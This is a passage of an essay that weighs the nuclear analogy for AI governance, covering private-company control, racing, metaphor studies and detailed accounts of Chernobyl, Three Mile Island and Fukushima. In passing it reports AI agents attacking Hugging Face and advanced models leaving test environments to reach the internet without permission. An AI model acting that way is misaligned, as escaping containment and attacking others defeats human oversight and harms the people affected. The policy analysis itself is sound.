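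India, for example, called its 1974 nuclear test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", a phrase that was more plausible then than it is now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised its members the benefits of peaceful explosions, which American and Soviet engineers hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. Most governments later stopped accepting the distinction between peaceful and military explosions, although the physics hadn't changed.

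Röhrlich's reply shows that negotiators can draw a line where no natural one exists. But physics made this much easier for nuclear negotiators. Uranium doesn't change suddenly at 20 per cent enrichment, yet once governments had chosen that figure, an inspector could measure whether a sample was above it. California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations was also chosen by people, but it measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is and doesn't reveal whether a user wants a medicine or a poison.

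AI's many uses also weaken one of the lessons about values. Germany could give up reactors because it had other ways to make electricity. AI has no obvious substitute, so a country would need much stronger convictions to give it up.

Kahn and Horowitz extend the point about general usefulness. They argue that AI is only one of many things that can help a country build weapons of mass destruction, and that having more people with physics doctorates also helps, yet nobody regulates that as a weapon. The comparison is not very good, because a physicist takes many years to train and may refuse to help, as al-Shahristani did in Iraq, while anyone who has a model's weights can run many copies of it and train it not to refuse.

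### Private companies in the lead

Klyman and Piliero write that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. The *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that these companies have strong commercial motives and move faster than governments can regulate them.

Gibbons is more concerned with who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which many Americans dislike. But voters choose presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers can refuse orders that break the laws of war. The head of an AI company, who answers mainly to investors, can release a model that other people use to harm millions. Gibbons concludes that corporate goodwill "is not a sound policy option".

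The US military and AI companies also have different goals. The military aims for "surety", its term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control, whereas AI companies make money by getting their models to as many people as possible. Gibbons accepts that the companies have taken some modest precautions, such as first sharing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with trusted users who could repair security weaknesses. Even so, surety looks much harder to achieve for models than for bombs, and Gibbons cites the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face as evidence.

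These differences count heavily against lessons from nuclear weapons, which have always belonged to governments, but much less against lessons from nuclear power. Profit-seeking companies own most American reactors, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A power company sells electricity and keeps the reactor, just as an AI company can sell access to a model on its own servers and keep the weights. The comparison fails if the AI company publishes the weights, because others can then run the model themselves.

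Reactor owners had a regulator that could shut them down, and AI companies mostly do not. This difference comes from government choices, which could still change, whereas no law can change the technical fact that software can be copied.

### An advantage that grows by degrees

Kahn and Horowitz argue that the value of nuclear weapons is binary. A country either has one or doesn't, and even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms its position. They see AI as more like electricity or the combustion engine, which became more useful as they improved. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, makes the related prediction that artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most kinds of mental work) will follow the path of earlier information technologies, adding to what states already have.

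A technology without a clear threshold is hard to ban. The nine nuclear-armed states are easy to identify, but there is no agreed test for when a country has become an AI power. Capping AI is also difficult because, according to Klyman and Piliero, its advantages don't plateau as those of nuclear weapons do. A country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another thousand warheads, so it can accept a limit on them without giving up much, whereas a country whose models are slightly better than its rival's may gain a lot from improving them again. This difference mostly weakens the lessons that people draw from arms control.

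This contrast is too sharp. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads by the mid-1980s, nearly all of them American or Soviet, so the two governments evidently thought that numbers still mattered long after they had built their first bombs. AI might also have a threshold. Kahn and Horowitz accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could give whoever built it a lasting lead, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Much of the disagreement over this difference is therefore about how capable AI will become, and people who expect superintelligence soon have more reason to compare AI to nuclear weapons.

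Gradual improvement should also make AI easier for institutions to manage, provided that it isn't too fast. A regulator can learn from the failures of one model before a more powerful one appears, whereas nobody could learn about nuclear war by first observing a small one.

### No event like Hiroshima

The *Foreign Affairs* essay says that AI has not had a moment like the bombing of Hiroshima, when fear turned into political action. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that advanced models had left test environments and reached the internet without permission. The incidents alarmed officials in Washington, but they did no large-scale damage and were remote from most people's lives. The essay concludes that such incidents are unlikely by themselves to create lasting pressure for oversight, a point repeated in Digi24's Romanian summary, *„Norocul se poate epuiza”* ("Luck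 can run out").

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilise people over AI, points out that public opinion matters because elected politicians respond to it. Before ChatGPT, Americans were not very worried about AI. In a 2019 survey by the research group GovAI, they rated 15 global risks by the harm each could do. Weapons of mass destruction ranked first, with an average of 3.04, and harmful consequences of AI ranked second from bottom, with 2.29. People have had many more reasons to worry about AI since then, so the gap may well be smaller now.

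The critics rely on a neat account of what happened after Hiroshima. Röhrlich says it is too simple to think that the shock convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Governments took 12 years to set up the IAEA, and several leading figures of the time thought that nobody could prevent the spread. Hiroshima made governments afraid of the bomb, but it also proved that the bomb worked, which made some of them want it more. Stalin sped up the Soviet bomb project within weeks, and Britain, France and China had all tested their own weapons by 1964.

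Hatz also reports a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. They don't expect a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

Reactor history fits the critics' account even less well. The accident at Three Mile Island caused no known deaths, yet it led American reactor companies to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The lack of an AI equivalent of Hiroshima is therefore a better reason to doubt that a treaty is coming than to doubt that the AI industry could reform itself after a much smaller accident.

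### If nobody can control the materials

If the critics are right that controls on chips and weights will fail, more will depend on institutions and culture. This seems to support the argument that the outcomes of AI will depend on people and organisations, but it does not show that institutions and culture will be adequate restraints.

An example with invented numbers shows the gap. Suppose a dangerous project causes a catastrophe only if it gets past all three kinds of restraint, and each restraint fails independently.

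| | Material controls fail | Institutions fail | Culture fails | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three restraints | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| No material controls | 100% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| No material controls, weaker institutions | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

In the second row, institutions and culture are as reliable as before, but they are the only protection, so the risk is ten times higher. To bring it back to 1 per cent, they would have to fail together once in 100 times instead of once in 10.

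The third row is probably closer to the truth for any institution that works by inspecting materials. The IAEA is strong partly because its inspectors can weigh nuclear material. Inspectors who were just as honest and well trained could still find much less if they had to look for copies of a file.

There is also some doubt about how much nuclear institutions achieved even with materials to count. Afina and Lewis call IAEA safeguards "extraordinarily successful", with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. The *Foreign Affairs* essay says that people who use the nuclear comparison flatter the nuclear record, and that pressure from the superpowers and the cost of a bomb often mattered more:

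- South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes because the United States offered protection and trade, and threatened to end military support.
- Sweden and Switzerland stopped mainly because of the expense.
- Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies and began to cooperate with each other.
- India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to withstand outside pressure, and all four got the bomb.

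Some of its history is also oversimplified. It credits Israeli air strikes with destroying Iraq's programme, though Iraq responded to the 1981 attack by enriching uranium in secret. But its main point is sound, and it suggests a worse outlook for AI. American pressure worked on South Korea because South Korea needed American protection, which China does not need. Cost deterred Sweden from building nuclear weapons, but copying an AI model costs almost nothing.

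The critics also have proposals. Klyman and Piliero argue that governments that can't contain a technology can still restrain how others behave. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships, without limiting the ships themselves. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking.

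The naval agreement has a better record than the 2015 promise on commercial hacking. A collision damages both ships, and both crews can see who caused it. Chinese commercial hacking seems to have fallen for a while after 2015, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Misuse of AI will often be as hard to see as hacking, so a promise about AI without verification may not last much longer than the hacking promise did.

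Other critics prefer models from outside the military. Kahn and Horowitz recommend the standards bodies that serve civil aviation and telecommunications. Afina and Lewis suggest something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, think governing AI at home is more urgent than an international framework. All of these proposals depend on competent organisations and on people who take the rules seriously. Most of the critics end up near the nuclear comparison's conclusion about people and organisations, even though they reject the comparison.

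Hatz replies to the critics that differences can be instructive, since it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. In one of the works she reviewed, for example, Hickey studied the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 and concluded that inspectors need a technical way to distinguish permitted systems from restricted ones. AI systems mostly lack a feature that would allow this, so Hickey recommends developing one before anyone needs it for a treaty.

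### Does the comparison do harm?

Some critics think the comparison is dangerous as well as inaccurate. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI, and that in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

The original Manhattan Project is an odd example to cite in favor of racing. Szilard wrote the 1939 letter that alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, and Einstein signed it, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Late in 1944, Allied intelligence officers found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American project continued. According to Gibbons, signing the letter became Einstein's biggest regret.

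Nuclear strategy can also supply an argument against racing. Kluth compares two games that Cold War strategists used. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If AI is like this, a rival's decision to race is a reason to race too. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and a crash is the worst result for both. A driver who is sure that the other won't swerve should swerve. If the AI race could end in extinction, as Kluth thinks possible, Chicken is the better model and a rival's determination is a reason to slow down. But Chicken also rewards a driver for looking reckless. Which game fits better depends on whether losing the race would be worse than the crash, and people who argue about AI already disagree about that.

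A second objection is that the comparison brings the wrong kind of danger to mind. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that likening AI to a sudden nuclear attack encourages the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the worst moments of the arms race. It prefers to compare AI with nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause harvests to fail around the world. Like those effects, AI-generated disinformation and political polarisation spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. This is therefore an argument for replacing one nuclear analogy with another.

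Afina and Lewis complained in 2023 that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from harm that AI was already doing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. Kahn and Horowitz similarly say that nuclear-style schemes take time away from practical ones. Both complaints are plausible, but neither essay offers evidence that the attention would otherwise have gone to better causes.

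No published experiment seems to have tested whether comparing AI with nuclear technology changes anyone's mind. The closest study, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, reports an experiment within a nationally representative online survey. Participants who read a text presenting AI as social progress were more supportive of AI than those who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Some participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. The pictures had no effect by themselves, but they changed the effect of the text.

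That experiment shows that a description can influence support for AI, but it can't show that a metaphor caused the effect, because one text was favourable and the other was a warning. To test the nuclear comparison, researchers would need to give everyone the same facts, vary only whether the text likened AI to nuclear weapons, aviation or electricity, and then ask separately about racing and about treaties. *From tools to thieves* (2025) asked members of the public for their own metaphors for AI. The answers show how people already see AI, but not how they respond to a politician's comparison.

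Research on other subjects suggests that metaphors have small effects. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky found that people who read a description of crime as a "beast" were more likely to suggest tougher policing than people who read one of crime as a "virus". Gerard Steen and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2014 and found no such effect. In a 2002 review, Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard put the average correlation between metaphor use and persuasion at about 0.07, which would account for roughly half of 1 per cent of the variation in people's attitudes. If the nuclear comparison is typical, it will change few voters' minds by itself. It may matter more among officials, who can fund an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

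## Did culture or design cause the reactor accidents?

The nuclear comparison is a good guide to AI only if nuclear history supports it, however persuasive it is. Reactor accidents are a good test because investigators have studied them in great detail. If people and organisations mattered most, well-run plants should have survived conditions that wrecked badly run plants with similar equipment. Good equipment should have protected the public despite serious staff mistakes if technical controls mattered most.

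### How experts explained Chernobyl in 1986

On the night of 25 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine prepared a safety test on reactor 4. They wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could power essential equipment until the emergency diesel generators started. They planned to hold the reactor at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, less than a third of full power. But the power fell to 30 megawatts. To raise it even to 200, they had to pull out most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so restrain the chain reaction.

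The operators started the test anyway. At 1.23 a.m. the power surged, and Soviet experts later calculated that it reached 100 times its normal maximum within four seconds. The explosion destroyed the reactor, and the graphite inside it burned for days. Thirty-one plant and emergency workers died, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people.

That August, a Soviet delegation explained the accident to international experts in Vienna. The IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) summarised the meeting in the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The group attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", and said that features of the reactor had made their effects worse. It concluded that good procedures needed the support of a "nuclear safety culture".

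The group warned that it would be surprising if a report written so quickly turned out to be correct in every detail. Six years later, with two new Soviet investigations to draw on, it revised its account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. Several of the violations had not been violations at all:

- **Running at low power.** INSAG-1 said that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts. No such rule existed, though it should have.
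- **Switching off the emergency cooling.** The chief engineer had authorised this, and it made no difference to the accident. But leaving it off for 11 hours, while the reactor ran at half power, showed how lightly people took such systems.
- **Running all eight cooling pumps.** No document prohibited it, although the flow through some of the pumps was above the limit.
- **Blocking an automatic shutdown.** Normal procedures required operators to block this one at low power. INSAG-1 had said the shutdown would have saved the reactor. By 1992 the group thought it might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner.

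A shutdown could destroy the reactor because of two faults in its design.

### Steam and control rods

The first fault was that steam sped up the reaction. Slow neutrons are much better than fast ones at splitting uranium-235, and in most power reactors the cooling water slows them down. If the water boils away, the neutrons stay fast and the reaction dies down. Chernobyl's reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type in which blocks of graphite slowed the neutrons. The water mainly cooled the fuel, but it also absorbed some neutrons. When it turned to steam, which is much less dense, it absorbed fewer, so the reaction sped up and produced more heat and more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, because the steam bubbles are "voids" in the water.

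The danger of losing water from an RBMK depended on the fuel. Well under 1 per cent of the neutrons in a reactor appear seconds after the fission that produced them. A reaction that needs these late neutrons to sustain itself grows slowly enough for people and machines to control. If something boosts the reaction by more than the late neutrons contribute, the reaction can multiply many times within a second. In an RBMK with fresh fuel, losing all the water would have weakened the reaction by about twice the late neutrons' contribution. With the partly used fuel that an RBMK normally held, it would have strengthened the reaction by four to five times that contribution. The design documents claimed that the effect was safe with both kinds of fuel.

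Experts at the Vienna meeting knew about this fault. An American delegate told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that Western regulators would "absolutely not" accept it. But the Soviet delegation did not mention the fault in the control rods.

Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. In an emergency shutdown, the rods came down at no more than 0.4 metres a second, so for about the first three seconds the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there grew stronger. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, far longer than the surge lasted.

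INSAG now thought that lowering the rods had probably been decisive, but nobody could be sure what had started the surge. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and went to prison for it, believed that even INSAG-7 was too hard on the staff. He argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the flow of cooling water had dropped by only 10 per cent during the test, and that the automatic controls had coped. That would make the shutdown itself the trigger. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but INSAG thought the exact trigger hardly mattered, since a failed pump or a burst pipe could have caused nearly the same accident.

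### What the second diagnosis changed

Better operators would probably have prevented the Chernobyl accident. The crew on duty changed the test on the spot when they couldn't reach the planned power, and they raised more control rods than the rules allowed. But in a reactor that slowed down as its water boiled, the same mistakes would probably only have ruined the test. The Soviet Union also had 14 other reactors of the same type in 1986, so replacing one crew would not have done much for public safety.

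Even the rule about rods was partly a problem of design. Operators had to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but the computer that calculated the current figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to update it. The staff also thought the rule was there to keep the power evenly spread, and didn't realise that raising too many rods made the steam problem worse.

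INSAG still concluded that the accident "flowed from deficient safety culture" throughout Soviet nuclear power, including design and regulation. Engineers had discovered the rod fault in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised to correct it, but made no changes. People apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. Chernobyl's operators also didn't know what had caused a serious accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad in 1975. The Soviet regulator had approved the design although it broke many of the country's own rules, and the regulator was not independent enough to resist pressure for more electricity.

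This explanation is much better than the one from 1986 because it covers the people who could have fixed the reactor. The 1986 explanation shows how a cultural diagnosis can go wrong. The experts relied on a delegation from the government that had designed the reactor, and the delegation mostly blamed the operators. Anyone who accepted that account would have retrained the operators and left the control rods unchanged.

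After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet engineers reduced the effect of steam on the reactor's power, redesigned the control rods and made shutdowns faster. They also added a control room display showing how many rods were in the core. Several RBMKs are still running in Russia, and none has had a similar accident. That is some evidence that the technical changes worked, although operators also learned a great deal from the disaster.

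### Three Mile Island

American investigators had also attributed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island more to people than to equipment. The accident began with a fairly ordinary fault when pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel continued to give off heat. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed, but it only meant that the valve had received the signal to close.

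Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Another instrument seemed to show that the system had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, appointed by President Carter and led by John Kemeny, wrote in *Attitudes and practices* that the fundamental problems were "people-related problems and not equipment problems". The commission thought the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident.

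When the Kemeny Commission attributed the Three Mile Island accident to problems with "people", it meant much more than the operators. Manufacturers and regulators had concentrated on the worst equipment failure they could imagine, such as a break in a huge pipe, which happens so fast that machines have to respond. Small failures are more common and develop more slowly, and operators need to understand the plant to deal with them. Their training was often poor. According to MIT Technology Review, Kemeny recalled that one manufacturer's head of training was proudest of having banned engineers from teaching operators, because nobody could understand the engineers.

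The industry also had a warning before Three Mile Island. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was at low power, and somebody noticed the problem after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors then wrote memos asking the company to give operators clearer instructions. Three Mile Island's operators had not received those instructions when their valve stuck.

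That story strongly supports the commission's conclusion about organisations, but the commission separates people from equipment too sharply. A light that showed the valve's actual position would probably have led the operators to close a backup valve within minutes. The commission could reply that people chose the light, but people choose every piece of equipment in a power plant, so by that reasoning every equipment problem would be a people problem.

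Equipment also limited the harm. The crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both misunderstood what their reactors were doing, but Three Mile Island's thick reactor building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside, which protected the people living nearby. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review by Congress's auditors, reports that several studies found a negligible effect on people's physical health. Chernobyl's reactor had only partial containment, which could not survive the failure of more than a few of its fuel channels at once.

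### Fukushima and its neighbours

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami struck three nuclear plants on Japan's north-east coast. The plants had the same regulator and broadly similar reactors, so comparing them is about the best natural experiment in the history of nuclear accidents.

| | Onagawa | Fukushima Daini | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Tohoku Electric | Tepco | Tepco |
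| Height of the main site | 14.7 m | 12 m | 10 m |
| Approximate height of the tsunami | 13 to 14 m | 9 m | 13 to 15 m |
| Power lines still working | 1 | 1 | None |
| Result | Safe shutdown | Safe shutdown after emergency repairs | Three meltdowns |

Onagawa was the closest of the three plants to the epicentre. In *Onagawa*, Meshkati and Ryu (2014) attribute its survival to the safety culture of Tohoku Electric. The company's planning surveys suggested that past tsunamis had averaged about three metres, but it chose a site almost five times as high. It kept checking the plant against new estimates, and its staff knew what to do when a tsunami approached. Meshkati and Ryu give much of the credit to Yanosuke Hirai, a vice-president until 1975, who insisted on protecting the plant from natural disasters.

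Tepco made nearly the opposite choice at Daiichi. In 1967 it cut 25 metres off a 35-metre bluff to make equipment easier to deliver and to save on construction. Its engineers also wanted the plant on solid rock to make it safer in an earthquake. Tepco's later behaviour is harder to defend. In 2008 its own staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but managers asked for more research instead of strengthening the plant's defences. The Japanese parliament's investigation found that Tepco had used "delaying tactics", including lobbying. Yet *What happened at Fukushima* (McNeill and Adelstein, 2011) reports that Tepco's head of public relations said the tsunami had come "completely out of the blue".

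The comparison is good evidence that companies' decisions mattered, but weaker evidence for everything Meshkati and Ryu include under safety culture, because they assessed the two companies after learning which plant had melted down. IAEA inspectors who visited Onagawa in 2012 emphasised its equipment, saying the plant had survived because its design included enough of a safety margin and its safety systems had worked, according to the Star-Advertiser's *IAEA*.

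Onagawa was also lucky. By Meshkati and Ryu's figures, the wave peaked only 40 centimetres below the level of the site. Tohoku Electric reports a lower wave, but the earthquake had also lowered the ground by about a metre, so the margin was still less than a metre. The press article *Why the nuclear plant closest to the epicenter* says that Hirai's colleagues had thought 39 feet (about 12 metres) would be high enough. If the company had built at that height, the sea would have flooded the site. This story comes from one retired engineer's recollection, but if it is right, Onagawa may owe its survival more to a stubborn executive than to company-wide habits.

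Daini is the hardest case for a theory about company culture to explain. Tepco owned both Daini and Daiichi, and the same tsunami hit both, yet all four of Daini's reactors shut down safely. The wave there was lower and one power line still worked, which gave the staff time for an impressive recovery. They laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand to restart the cooling.

Even at Daiichi, the position of the equipment mattered. Only one of the site's 13 emergency diesel generators could still supply power after the tsunami. It served reactors 5 and 6, which stood on slightly higher ground. Neither reactor melted down, though both were already out of service for inspection.

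A simple calculation shows why so many generators helped so little. Suppose that each of two generators fails 1 time in 100, independently of the other. Both will fail in 1 of every 10,000 emergencies. If 1 emergency in 1,000 also includes a flood that disables both, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000. Adding a third generator beside them lowers that only to about 10 in 10,000, while moving one of the original two uphill lowers it to about 1 in 10,000.

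### Was the disaster "Made in Japan"?

The parliamentary commission on the Fukushima disaster published its findings in July 2012. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote in the English edition that the disaster was "Made in Japan". He blamed habits he considered deeply Japanese, such as obedience, reluctance to question authority and loyalty to the group. He thought other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. The Japanese edition did not include this passage.

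Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who studies Japan, objected in the *Financial Times* that month. He called blaming culture a cop-out, because if culture explains what people do, nobody has to take responsibility for it. He argued that people choose how to act, and he wanted attention on the choices that particular executives and officials had made.

Onagawa supports Curtis's argument. Its managers were Japanese, like Tepco's, and so were the staff at Daini, so national culture can't explain why the plants had such different results. At Daiichi, the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, ignored Tepco's instruction to stop pumping seawater into a reactor, which doesn't fit an explanation based on obedience. At most, culture could help explain why Japan's regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, didn't force Tepco to act. But American regulators had similar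 trouble before Three Mile Island, so the problem wasn't unique to Japan.

The commission's findings were much more specific than its chairman's preface. They described collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco, which is an institutional problem that calls for an independent regulator rather than a change in national character.

Curtis's warning also applies to company culture. In the blog post *TMI Lessons*, Devanney complains that both main inquiries into Three Mile Island "tread very lightly when it comes to accountability". Describing a failure as cultural can spread the blame so widely that nobody loses a job. The opposite mistake is also possible. Soviet courts jailed Dyatlov and others at Chernobyl, but not the reactor's designers. Responsibility can be hard to prove, too. In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former Tepco executives, after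 lower courts had decided that they could not have reliably foreseen such a large tsunami.

### Can a survey predict trouble?

Investigators made all of these diagnoses after an accident, when they knew what they were looking for. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, measured safety culture at plants that had not had an accident. In the summer of 2010, they invited 6,333 randomly chosen workers to complete a survey and got 2,876 usable replies from 63 sites, or 97 per cent of American nuclear plants.

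Workers rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers started with 110 statements and kept 60, which fell into nine groups, such as management's commitment to safety, the quality of training and staff's willingness to ask questions. They averaged the answers at each site, then compared each average with records of the site's performance in 2010 and 2011.

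Correlations range from −1 to 1. A negative number here means that sites with better survey scores tended to have fewer problems. An asterisk marks results that Morrow and colleagues counted as statistically significant.

| Problem at the plant | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspectors' findings that suggested wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
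| Harmful events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Electricity lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injuries to staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The study correlated the overall survey score with 11 measures in each of the two years, and 13 of the 22 correlations were significant. Chance alone would produce about one, so there is almost certainly a real connection, though a modest one. Survey scores and shutdowns shared about 14 per cent of their variation in 2010 and 7 per cent in 2011, as measured by the squared correlation.

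Workers at nearly every plant strongly agreed with statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", with an average score of 6.54 out of 7. These answers were unrelated to most of the performance measures, partly because they varied so little. Views of management's commitment to safety varied more and were related to most of the measures. This fits the view that organisations matter more than the values of the people in them, though workers may also have overstated their own sense of responsibility.

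The main difficulty is telling cause from effect. A good culture may prevent shutdowns, but a year of shutdowns may also make workers think worse of their managers. The 2010 records covered the whole year, including months before the survey. The 2011 results are more useful because they came afterwards, but a plant with old equipment could have unhappy staff in 2010 and breakdowns in both years. Some of the measures also overlap with what the survey was meant to measure, since inspectors' findings partly reflect their opinion of how well people work. Morrow and colleagues accept that their study cannot establish cause, and suggest repeating the survey over several years.

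Two of the three researchers worked for the American regulator, the NRC, and the other for INPO. Both organisations already believed in safety culture, which could have biased the study, but this is a small worry because the researchers reported the weak results along with the strong ones. A larger worry is that none of these plants melted down. The study links safety culture to fairly minor problems, and meltdowns might have different causes.

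### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought the worst accidents do have a different cause. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which begins with Three Mile Island, he argued that some systems will eventually have a catastrophe however good their managers are. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators can't see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a mix-up in one department rarely stops the others. Perrow thought nuclear plants were both highly complex and very tightly coupled, and that society should abandon them.

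He also thought that running them required two things an organisation couldn't do together. Their complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, but their tight coupling requires strict central rules, because there is no time for discussion.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to run hazardous technology with few serious accidents. They spent long periods with air traffic controllers, on American aircraft carriers and with the company that ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. La Porte and Paula Consolini described the results in a 1991 article. Officers on a carrier normally give orders down a strict hierarchy, but when planes are landing, authority moves to whoever knows most about the immediate problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.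 These organisations also trained constantly, kept backups for people as well as equipment, and rewarded staff for reporting their own mistakes. This work became known as high reliability theory.

If Perrow is right, good management can make accidents rarer but can't remove the danger, and extra safety devices may add to it by making the system more complex. If the Berkeley group is right, plants with these habits should have much better safety records than similar plants without them, and backups should usually help. La Porte denied that the two theories were direct rivals. He said his group had never claimed that any organisation was free from accidents, and had only asked how some had so few.

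Three Mile Island fits Perrow's description of small failures that combined to confuse the operators. But it was partly foreseeable, because nearly the same thing had happened at Davis-Besse. As the Berkeley group would expect, an industry that passed on its lessons could have prevented it. Chernobyl was also complex and extremely fast, but the fault in the control rods had been common knowledge among RBMK engineers for three years. At Fukushima, one wave disabled most of the backups together, which supports Perrow's doubts about backups. However, the danger was simple, and Tepco's staff had calculated it in advance.

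In all three cases, somebody in the industry knew about the danger before the accident. This counts against the strongest reading of Perrow, that nobody could have known. He has a good reply, which is that large organisations receive thousands of warnings and can only tell afterwards which ones mattered. Deciding between the two explanations would require studying all the warnings engineers raised, including the many that led to nothing. If the important warnings looked no different from the rest, acting on them would have been largely a matter of luck.

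Onagawa and Daini give the Berkeley group's theory some support, but the group chose the cases it studied for their good records, and a good record proves little when accidents are rare. Both this theory and Perrow's are also hard to refute. Perrow said only that accidents would happen eventually, so a long period without one doesn't contradict him. And when a supposedly reliable organisation has an accident, defenders of the Berkeley theory can say that it was never reliable.

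Meltdowns are too rare for counting them to settle the argument soon. Suppose half of the world's 400 or so reactors are well run and have one meltdown every 10,000 reactor-years, while the other half have one every 5,000. After 50 years, we would expect one meltdown in the first group and two in the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Near misses are more common than accidents, and the NRC already estimates how close serious incidents at American plants came to damaging the core. Researchers could measure the culture of each plant in advance, as Morrow and colleagues did, and track its near misses for ten or twenty years. They would also have to compare simpler reactors with more complicated ones. The Berkeley group would have the better case if good management greatly reduced near misses at the complicated plants, and Perrow would have the better case if those plants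 had many more near misses than the simpler ones even under the best managers.

### How far culture and design can be separated

When an accident needed both a cultural failure and a design flaw, there is no good way to divide it into percentages due to each. At Chernobyl, different control rods might have prevented the explosion, and so might a crew that had abandoned the test. Either change could have prevented all of the damage, so 100 per cent of it could be attributed to each cause.

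"Culture" also becomes too broad to be useful if it includes every decision anyone made about a reactor. A badly designed rod and a low sea wall would then both be cultural failures, and no accident could count against the theory that culture was the cause. It is better to ask who could have changed a particular piece of equipment, what they knew and what stopped them. For Chernobyl, those questions lead to the chief designer and a weak regulator, and for Fukushima, to the managers who received the 2008 calculation.

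Culture and design still differ in some ways despite this objection. Design lasts longer. Hirai left Tohoku Electric 36 years before the tsunami, and the ground at Onagawa was still high enough in 2011, regardless of how brave or attentive the staff were. Bad design lasts too, which is why Chernobyl's operators were running a reactor with a fault that their superiors had known about for years. But no designer thinks of everything. At Daini, the design failed to protect the cooling system, and the reactors were safe only because people worked out what to do.

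The accidents therefore support only part of the claim that people and organisations decided nuclear outcomes. They give good reason to think companies and regulators mattered more than national character or individual workers' good intentions. They don't show that technical controls mattered less than organisations, because the organisations did most of their good or harm through the equipment they chose. Tepco could probably have prevented the meltdowns without changing its workers' values, by making a few rooms watertight and putting some generators on higher ground. Its staff calculated the height of the wave about three years before the accident, but nobody with the authority to order the work did so.

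## Why no nuclear weapon has gone off in war or by accident since 1945

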